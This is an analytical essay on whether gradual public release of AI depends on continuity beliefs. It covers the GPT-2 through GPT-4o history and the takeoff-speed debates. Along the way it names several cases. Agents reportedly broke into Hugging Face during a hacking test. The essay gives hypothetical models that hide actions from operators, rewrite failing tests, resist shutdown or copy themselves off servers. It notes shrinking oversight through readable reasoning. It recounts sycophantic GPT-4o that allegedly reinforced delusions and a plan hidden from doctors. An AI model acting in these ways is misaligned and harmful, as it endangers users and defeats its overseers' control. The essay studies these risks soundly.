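# Iterative deployment of AI: how far the case for gradual public release depends on continuity beliefs rather than on the probability of catastrophe

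## What iterative deployment is and where the policy came from

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI systems to the public in steps and using the lessons from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the term for its own practice since at least 2022. Supporters argue that a developer can test a system for months and still not foresee what people will do with it. Some lessons about harm come only from public use (learning by doing), while others come from testing and study without it (lab learning). Supporters think lab learning alone will miss too much.

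A developer can instead hold back, continuing to build and study systems but releasing none to the public until it judges them safe. It may still be making its most dangerous system out of public view. Restricted release lies between these policies, with the developer giving only selected users access to a system or some of its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several tools for controlling access, including staged release to limited groups, online services that the developer controls, and licences that forbid certain uses. A pause on development goes further than any of these because it stops companies from building more capable systems as well as releasing them, though they might go on selling the systems they already have.

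Public argument about AI risk often focuses on the probability of catastrophe (informally "p(doom)"), which is a person's stated chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. A moderate figure is roughly 5 to 30 percent. This figure alone does not determine whether someone should favour or oppose public releases. Suppose two people both say 20 percent. One fears that a company will develop a powerful system in secret and release it to an unprepared world, so she has a reason to want more frequent releases. The other fears a system that looks much like its harmless predecessor until millions of people depend on it, so he has a reason to want releases stopped. The probability might still matter a great deal once their other beliefs are fixed, but whether it does is an open question.

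The first of those other beliefs is continuity, meaning that each system differs modestly from the last and its failures resemble those of the next. The case for iterative deployment also depends on three premises. First, failures must be recoverable, meaning that the harm is limited and someone can correct the cause before it recurs at larger scale. Second, early failures must give informative warnings. The useful ones are warning shots, which are harmful or nearly harmful events that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. Third, society must adapt through exposure, meaning that people and institutions change their habits, defences and laws because they use or encounter released systems. One of these premises can hold while another fails. For example, a developer might repair a failure in an afternoon but learn nothing from it about the next model.

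### GPT-2 and staged release

The policy can be traced to GPT-2, a much weaker system than today's, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text) with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model and publishing a much smaller one because it feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Its examples were misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it would at best reduce the number who did so at first and give the field more time for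 discussion.

OpenAI began staging the release in May, when it released the next size up (355 million parameters by its later count) and shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security. The gaps between stages were meant to give people time to examine each model and gauge the effects of its release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, likewise explains that staging allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

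In August OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, along with findings from researchers at Cornell, who had shown people news articles written by GPT-2. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a disinformation operation might. In one cohort 72 percent judged the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change the plan.

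When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported that people had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May one. The small rise over the August model made the company more inclined to publish. This reasoning relied on a continuity belief, and a better grounded one than usual, because OpenAI had measured the difference between adjacent models before the release, though only for credibility. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

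It's hard to say how much the nine months achieved. GPT-2 did little visible harm, but we can't tell whether that was because the model was too weak to do much, because staging worked, or because the harm went unseen. OpenAI also didn't fully control the pace. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019, and one of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version. A later case went worse for the developer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and that the model's weights (the file of learned parameters that anyone can copy and run) leaked 12 days later.

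GPT-2's staged release also differed from what OpenAI later meant by iterative deployment. OpenAI had already trained the full model when it published the smallest version, so the stages were different sizes of a single system. For most of 2019, it shared the largest version only with partners while releasing smaller ones to the public.

### From GPT-3 to "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

OpenAI changed its release method for GPT-3, the successor model. From June 2020 it gave developers access through an online interface, which let it watch how they used the model and cut off those who abused it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared for political disinformation, but stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist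 fantasies. The company had also capped the length of generated text because it thought influence operations needed long articles, but a pilot study then suggested that the cap had little effect on violations.

This is decent evidence that developers learn things from use that they fail to forecast. It comes from the company's own records, and the company had a product to sell, but the specific surprises are believable. It is weaker evidence for release to everyone, because OpenAI learned at least some of this while access was restricted. It started GPT-3 as a private beta, tried out new uses with small numbers of customers, and ended the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could catch misuse. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, free and open to the public, it called the launch the latest step in its "iterative deployment" and said that lessons from earlier models had shaped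 the safeguards.

The general argument followed in February 2023, in OpenAI's statement "Planning for AGI and Beyond". It used AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are relatively low. It also argued that deploying weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". All three premises appear in this argument, though recoverability, which appears in the remark about low stakes, is perhaps the least explicit.

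The statement had more reservations than its critics and admirers tend to remember. OpenAI wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, for instance if deployment empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and it thought the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. So the company considered gradual release compatible with a slowdown in development. It also expected that even a transition with a slow start would go "pretty quickly in the final stages", which is awkward for a policy that depends on having time between steps. It gave no figure for the size of the danger and said only that it would operate as if the risks were existential.

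### The argument of 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, bases its case for deployment on continuity. The company used to picture the arrival of AGI as a discontinuous moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous world", it reasoned, people can only practise for that moment, by treating today's weak systems with more caution than their power seems to call for. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. This is one of several senses of continuity, and a loose one. In the "continuous world", the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so the company concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

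If the current system resembles the next, studying it is worthwhile, but that alone doesn't justify public release, because a developer can study a system in a laboratory or with a few hundred trusted users. To justify release, OpenAI adds two premises, that real-world use reveals threats (informative warnings) and that society adapts by engaging with the technology as it develops (adaptation through exposure). It offers no comparable defence of recoverability, although its own list of possible outcomes ranges from harm to one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

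OpenAI does not cite a probability of catastrophe at any step of its argument. A reader who puts that probability at 2 percent and one who puts it at 25 percent could both accept the whole argument, or both reject it at the same step. OpenAI's explanation of why people disagree also relies on beliefs about continuity rather than on that probability. It called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected discontinuous progress saw a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

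That explanation leaves out at least one kind of critic. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off spending on AI and brought OpenAI capital, and that these effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous. Someone could believe that progress is continuous and still regret the launch because it sped up a race, a drawback the 2023 statement had already mentioned.

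OpenAI kept some reservations in 2025 as well. It wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it might deploy the model only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of discontinuous thinking, and later changed how it described the case. In the text that Mowshowitz quoted, the discontinuous view led developers to treat current systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", and OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2 "when we didn't release the model". In the later version on OpenAI's page, the view is that "safety lessons come from" treating today's systems with "outsized caution", and the company "initially didn't release" GPT-2.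 OpenAI made the edit quickly, as *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) was already quoting the later wording on 7 March. The later version is kinder to the decision, because it presents caution as a source of lessons rather than a disproportionate reaction, and "initially" acknowledges that a release followed. But it still attributes the decision to a theory that OpenAI has given up.

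Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, rejected that account. He was a co-author of the 2019 announcement and the first-listed author of the 2022 post on lessons from misuse. He praised most of the new document, as Nolan reports, but said that the handling of GPT-2 was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its care. In his view, "none of it" had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he also held that the caution was appropriate given the information available at the time.

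Brundage objected more to the burden of proof this implied. If GPT-2 becomes the standard example of needless alarm, anyone who wants to delay a later model needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems. In posts that Nolan quoted, he said that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the company had written the passage that way and what it hoped to gain by belittling caution.

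Brundage is mostly right about the history. In the 2019 documents, OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding the model and did not cite a sudden leap to AGI. But OpenAI's reading has some merit, because the staged release was partly a rehearsal. In February 2019, OpenAI expected its security concerns to grow over time and wanted a case study in publication norms. In November, it finished the staged plan, even though others had by then released larger models, so that developers of future powerful models would have a complete test case. Still, a developer can rehearse for a problem that grows steadily without believing in sudden jumps.

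The charge about the burden of proof is harder to establish, since it concerns what a text will encourage people to do. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which is hard to reconcile with demanding overwhelming evidence. Still, the worry has some merit. GPT-2's release was known to be harmless only afterwards, and Mowshowitz points out that iterative deployment is supposed to test the theory that a model is harmless while its developer can still turn it off. OpenAI could not recall the versions of GPT-2 it had published, though it kept control of the largest one until November. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment at the time of writing, on condition that developers also use it to work out when to stop. A forecast of misuse may also prove right later than expected. In *GPT-2 five years later*, a note on a retrospective by the former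 OpenAI researcher Jack Clark, Willison (2024) observes that training a model of GPT-2's class then cost about 20 dollars, so any protection from withholding GPT-2 was bound to be temporary.

If Brundage has the history right, OpenAI combined gradual release with strong caution in the same nine months, so the two are compatible. Believing in continuous progress therefore does not determine how cautious each step should be. A developer has to decide separately how long to wait between steps, how many people get access, and what finding would cancel the next release. It also has some choice over the size of each step. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. OpenAI has since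 applied the term to steps well short of public release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports pausing even limited internal access to a model after novel failures, and presents the experience as support for iterative deployment.

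## What it means to expect continuous progress

Trager doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ only a little. Someone who doesn't share that doubt could still reject the case for iterative deployment, because "continuous" covers four separate claims: that capabilities grow without large jumps, that the failures of one system resemble those of the next, that human control weakens gradually rather than ending at a threshold, and that publicly released systems stay close to the strongest ones inside laboratories. OpenAI's 2025 argument is mostly about capabilities, but the lessons OpenAI hopes to draw from each release also depend on the other three claims.

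Capabilities can grow smoothly while failures change in kind. Suppose one model can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators, and its successor can hide all of it. If both have aims the operators would object to, the weaker model has a reason to behave well and the stronger one doesn't. The example is from Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI. Conversely, a new model could be far better at programming than its predecessor and still cheat in the same way, by rewriting any test it can't pass.

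People can gradually lose control of AI even if its capabilities stay the same. For instance, a hospital might hand more decisions to the same software each year until its staff could no longer run the hospital without it. People can also lose control abruptly after a small gain in capability, for instance if a model only slightly better at breaking into computers is the first that can copy itself out of its developer's servers.

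The public can fall behind even if AI capabilities improve steadily inside the laboratory, as happened while OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. Developers have more control over whether the public keeps up than over the other forms of continuity, and they deliberately widen the gap when they withhold a model.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" (2018) is the best-known defence of gradual progress. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the roughly 3 percent that Christiano took as normal. Even his slow takeoff would therefore bring faster growth than the world economy has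 ever seen.

Christiano argued that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI was already changing quickly. He thought the history of technology mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

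Critics object that humans affect the world far more than chimpanzees do, even though their brains are similar. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build machines, whereas AI developers will aim directly at usefulness. He argued that a quantity tends to improve more smoothly when people are trying to improve it.

Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced little power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained only a small amount of new technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. On the chimpanzees, he argued that Christiano had explained why AI might follow a different curve from evolution but had not shown that the curve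 would be smooth. If a few genetic changes turned an ape brain into one that could eventually build reactors, some small changes in design bring very large gains in ability.

Yudkowsky is right that a close precursor doesn't guarantee a proportionate effect. This removes a reason to expect smooth progress but doesn't show that progress will be abrupt, and he described his own scenarios only as possibilities that nobody had ruled out. Since then, weaker AI systems have become useful well before AGI, which favours Christiano on one important point. Ordinary economic growth doesn't yet favour either view, because Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended, and the four-year doubling that Christiano expected could still come. Output may also be the wrong measure, since people could lose control of AI before the economy speeds up.

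*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress, still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. If iterative deployment works only when progress is gradual, his estimate implies a substantial chance that the policy would fail.

### Steep slopes and response times

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) explains why this dispute affects so many others. Kulveit distinguishes a true step, where a quantity jumps between values, from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. On a slope there are always systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but is bad at it. If deception develops continuously, a developer that keeps testing a model during training on tasks that could elicit deception will see unskilled attempts first and can slow down or stop. The developer can also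 use systems it has already aligned to help align their successors.

Kulveit observed that people who expect jumps in one respect tend to expect them in others, although the beliefs are logically independent. He suspected that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observation, which would explain why years of discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky did little to bring their views closer. He was giving his impression of a small field and had not surveyed it. If he is right, new evidence about AI will change fewer minds than one might hope.

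Whether developers can stop partway through continuous progress depends on how long it lasts. A commenter on the essay imagined an algorithm that goes from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours of training. This progress is continuous, but the continuity hardly helps the developer. Kulveit answered that a sensible developer would have automatic oversight and would halt training near the human level. He thought developers might have such oversight because an earlier, smaller AI disaster had frightened them. His reply therefore depends on informative warnings as well as continuity, and on the model not hiding its ability during tests.

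The commenter actually expected the climb to take a year or two, and thought this would also be too short, because the remaining safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter thought the distinction mattered less than whether AI would move faster than people could respond. This seems right for release policy, because a developer that needs six months to understand and correct a failure gains little from a smooth transition that takes three months.

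### Whether methods for weak systems work on strong ones

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, makes the most direct attack on the claim of similar failures. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that at some point an AI will master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in them, and that the training that made it obedient will not carry over in the same way. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

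Soares reasons that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately, because accurate thinking works everywhere, but that nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what its developers want. Evolution gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to reproduce. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares imagines a laboratory that successfully trains its AI to accept being shut down in video games and concludes that alignment is easy. The AI then becomes much more capable, perhaps without redesigning itself, and starts to resist shutdown, since it can achieve little once it is off.

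Soares conceded that good behaviour by weak models doesn't count against his view, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it's too late. He said that he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he couldn't specify those thresholds in advance. This makes his warning hard to test, and a developer deciding on its next release needs something it can test. The opposite view is that alignment carries over further than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out both views, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how far AI systems will act on their own and how far people will supervise them, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

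In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replied that developers never have to cross from one to the other in a single step, because they build a sequence of models and need to generalise only from the models so far to the next one. For a disaster to come without warning, some model would have to acquire secret goals, care about nothing short of taking over the world, identify with its successors, and wait quietly for a later generation to act. The participant thought this very unlikely and expected any tendency towards covert action to appear well before superintelligence.

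Opponents in the same discussion said that one step is special however small it is, because a model that could really take over has an option that none of its predecessors had. Whether developers get only one attempt at that step depends on whether failures can be undone. The opponents added that developers already see growing failures and patch them one by one. The gradualist is more convincing about how suspicious a long period without visible failures would be. But he also acknowledged that developers might explain the failures away and "still end up in a very bad place", so even on his account similar failures help only if developers act on them.

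Some recent evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Some of the training carried over to the new situation and some didn't, which falls well short of Soares's prediction. But Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, and he says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of it and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, OpenAI can't infer from one model's good behaviour that the next will behave well.

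### What the trend figures show

Capabilities are the easiest part of continuity to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 figures show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace therefore changed in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, which fits the expectation of growth without large jumps.

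METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in June 2026 that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it grows nearly threefold in six months, so a developer that releases a model every six months would take large steps even if growth were perfectly smooth.

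In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This measure therefore wouldn't reveal any jump in the strongest models since then. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported cyber security results above the earlier trend. A general index can thus stay on trend while a dangerous skill improves faster.

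Even a smooth index wouldn't establish that successive systems fail in similar ways. The score reflects how many tasks a model completes, and two models with the same score can behave very differently when they get stuck. One might ask for help while the other breaks into a server to find the answer. Averaging many tests can also hide a jump in one of them, and even steady improvement can eventually make a new kind of harm possible. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, so the index may be least informative about judgement and restraint.

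### The argument from unused computing power

OpenAI's 2023 statement on AGI also used continuity to argue for moving early. It said many at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon, followed by a slow takeoff. Part of the reason was "compute overhang", meaning computing power available for AI but not yet used. If everyone stopped training larger models for five years while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, a developer who then resumed training could use five years of improvements at once, and capabilities might jump. Each step stays smaller if developers use the chips as they arrive.

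OpenAI also thought that coordination would be easier on a shorter timeline. Supporters of the argument note that only a handful of companies now lead the field, and that many of them take the risk seriously. They also think time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems directly and governments can see what they are regulating. A six-month pause today that shortened the later, more dangerous period by three months would be worthwhile unless each month of that period were worth more than two months now. Nobody has measured how much a pause would shorten that period, or how the value of a month then compares with a month now.

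Supporters concede that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, so their case depends on the claim that waiting would make the takeoff faster, which may be false. A developer can't simply choose a slow takeoff, and if the decisive advance is a new algorithm, using up the spare chips beforehand may do little to make the takeoff more gradual. Governments that wanted a pause could slow chip production as well as training, because chip manufacture depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

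A more important weakness for iterative deployment is that the argument supports training larger models, which a company can do without releasing any of them. Release might even add to the unused computing power, because successful products attract investment, as Mowshowitz complained of ChatGPT, and investment pays for chips. Supporters can argue for release itself on the grounds that if a cautious company holds back and a rival later releases something similar, the public faces a larger jump than it otherwise would have. That is a reason to keep public systems near the frontier, but it doesn't depend on unused chips.

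### When AI systems do the research

Progress could become less gradual as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Tom Davidson's work, describes how early systems speed up research a little, while later ones with nearly human abilities do most of the research themselves and make it many times faster. The early stages then take slightly less time than expected, and the late stages take much less. In this picture, AI still passes through every level of ability, but it may pass through the most important ones too quickly for a policy of releasing systems, studying them and fixing their problems.

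Pachocki has a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. If development stays on its current path, he expects the systems of the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the past three, and increasingly to drive their own development. He doesn't say that one will cause the other. His "jumps" may be fast gains over several years rather than sudden steps, since he describes AI as becoming steadily more intelligent as developers use larger computers. Even so, his essay is much less reassuring than the "continuous world" of OpenAI's 2025 document. He calls for extreme caution and for slowing down where necessary to build confidence in safety measures.

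For now, jumps caused by automated research are a forecast, and the evidence that research is already speeding up is harder to interpret. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That figure measures the amount of work, and three days of machine work might contribute less to a discovery than one good idea from a person. Business Today reported that OpenAI also wrote that month that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that without sufficient safeguards AI could come to advance faster than people can understand or supervise.

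Automated research could also leave public systems behind internal ones. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky described a company that first uses an AI on its own experiments and then has the next generation work on improving itself, while the staff argue about whether to tell an outsider. The company never has to release anything in this scenario. The public could be learning from a model several generations old while capabilities rose smoothly inside the company. Pachocki's appeal to internal results is a mild example of how outsiders already see less than the company does.

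### Gradual progress that ends badly

Christiano himself described how gradual progress could lead to catastrophe. In the first scenario of *What failure looks like* (2019), people train AI systems to pursue easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes, because safety itself is hard to measure. The systems become very good at this, society comes to depend on them, and people slowly lose the ability to steer it. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. They spread through the economy until a war or some other shock makes many of them fail at once and people can't regain control, so control ends suddenly even though capabilities have grown gradually.

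Kulveit drew the same conclusion, writing that "continuity does not imply safety". He could imagine a world in which developers align each system almost perfectly and humans still end up powerless and unable to understand what is happening. OpenAI already provides a small example of control weakening gradually. It relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they act, but Pachocki reports that it can depend on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI noticed the decline in time to look for remedies, as a believer in continuity would hope, but it hasn't yet found one that reverses it.

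Continuity can still make catastrophe less likely, so beliefs about continuity affect estimates of its probability. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's views, guessed that a three-year window for working on nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look "3x less likely". Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 30 percent if progress is sudden and 10 percent if it is gradual, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it will be sudden. Her overall estimate is about 17 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 17 percent in both cases has the same overall estimate, but much less reason to care whether releases come in small steps.

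### Why Sutskever came to favour incremental release

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that planned to build superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. He saw merit in avoiding market competition because it forces companies into difficult trade-offs. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had changed his mind over the past year: "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He hedged about whether this would change SSI's plans. He also said that even the direct route would include gradual release, so the choice was about what to release first.

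The reason he gave was that a premise had changed, and he cited no change in the probability of catastrophe. He said future AI is so unlike present AI that even most people who work on it can't imagine it, and that essays about it don't help much, so developers have to show people the AI itself. He predicted that when AI became visibly powerful, competing companies would cooperate on safety, and governments and the public would want to act. This is a belief about how people adapt when they see AI for themselves. He didn't say he had come to expect smoother progress, and his argument would be at least as strong if he expected a jump, since people would then need the preparation more.

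Sutskever's own picture of superintelligence makes it harder to rely on similar failures. He expects to release something like a very able student, which learns each job after it starts work. Patel pointed out that if many copies of one model did different jobs and pooled what they learned, the model could in effect become superintelligent without anybody redesigning it. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible. In that case, gradual release could itself cause the sudden gain in ability it was supposed to prevent, and the developer would have tested only a much weaker system before release.

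## Whether failures after release can be undone

If a developer has tested only a weaker system than the one people end up using, it will discover some failures after release. The case for iterative deployment then depends on whether those failures can be repaired. Someone has to notice the failure, the developer has to find its cause and withdraw or change the system, and the harm done in the meantime has to stay limited. If each of these four conditions had an independent 90 percent chance of being met, all four would be met only about 66 percent of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because a failure that goes unnoticed for longer usually does more harm.

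A developer can withdraw a system before it knows what went wrong, but it can't tell whether the replacement has the same fault until it finds the cause.

Withdrawing a system also doesn't undo the harm it has done. Taking a chatbot offline prevents more people from following its bad medical advice, but doesn't help those who already have. Such a failure can still count as recoverable if the harm is limited and someone can correct the cause in time.

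### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

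By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people were using each week.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' response. Its release process included no specific test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems.

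The trial with users was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured approval, and a model that tells users what they want to hear will do well on that measure. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the training and the trial probably shared a bias. A larger trial of the same kind might have made the company more confident without revealing the fault.

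OpenAI withdrew the update before it fully understood the cause. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second account, three days later, described an interaction between several changes, including the new ratings signal and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seemed to have weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

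The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. It had expected a "fairly subtle update", and afterwards it concluded that no launch is really small. This is a difficulty for a policy of small steps, which needs some way to tell which steps are small.

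The episode is good evidence that a developer can sometimes withdraw a faulty model quickly. It's weaker evidence that public release was the only way to find the fault, because the testers had noticed something and a sycophancy test might have caught the rest. The circumstances were also favourable, since users could see the fault in ordinary conversations, OpenAI still had the previous version, and it ran both on its own servers. A fault that appeared only in rare conversations, or that the model concealed, would have been much harder to detect in a weekend.

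### Why GPT-4o itself was harder to withdraw

After OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the earlier version stayed in ChatGPT. When OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, paying subscribers objected so strongly that the company brought it back. Some had become attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

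OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though outside developers could still use it in their own products. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI said it had used the months before the announcement to give newer models some of the warmth that people missed.

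OpenAI took about five days to reverse the update and about six months to complete a withdrawal it had already attempted. It had the technical means throughout, but its customers' dependence on the product delayed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. A hospital or a power company that depended on a model would have stronger grounds for objecting to its removal than people who missed its conversational style. This is awkward for supporters of iterative deployment, because the widespread use that teaches developers about a system can also make it harder to remove.

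### Deaths now in litigation

Several families allege that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death. Lawyers for the first groups of plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed it to foster dependency by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy and being more sycophantic. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that twelve cases be coordinated and paused them until they had a trial judge (*Order re: Petition for Coordination*). Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, links the coordinated cases to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*.

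Joining the cases does not determine whether the allegations are true, and the courts may never decide that in some of them. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that a similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, settled before the court ruled on the merits.

Some of the deaths came after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's suit continue alongside a state case over the mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge didn't rule on whether ChatGPT was responsible.

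The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, sued on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a roughly 25-day plan for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. The medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) stresses that the allegations are unproven and that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI's spokesperson said newer models better recognised when someone needed urgent care.

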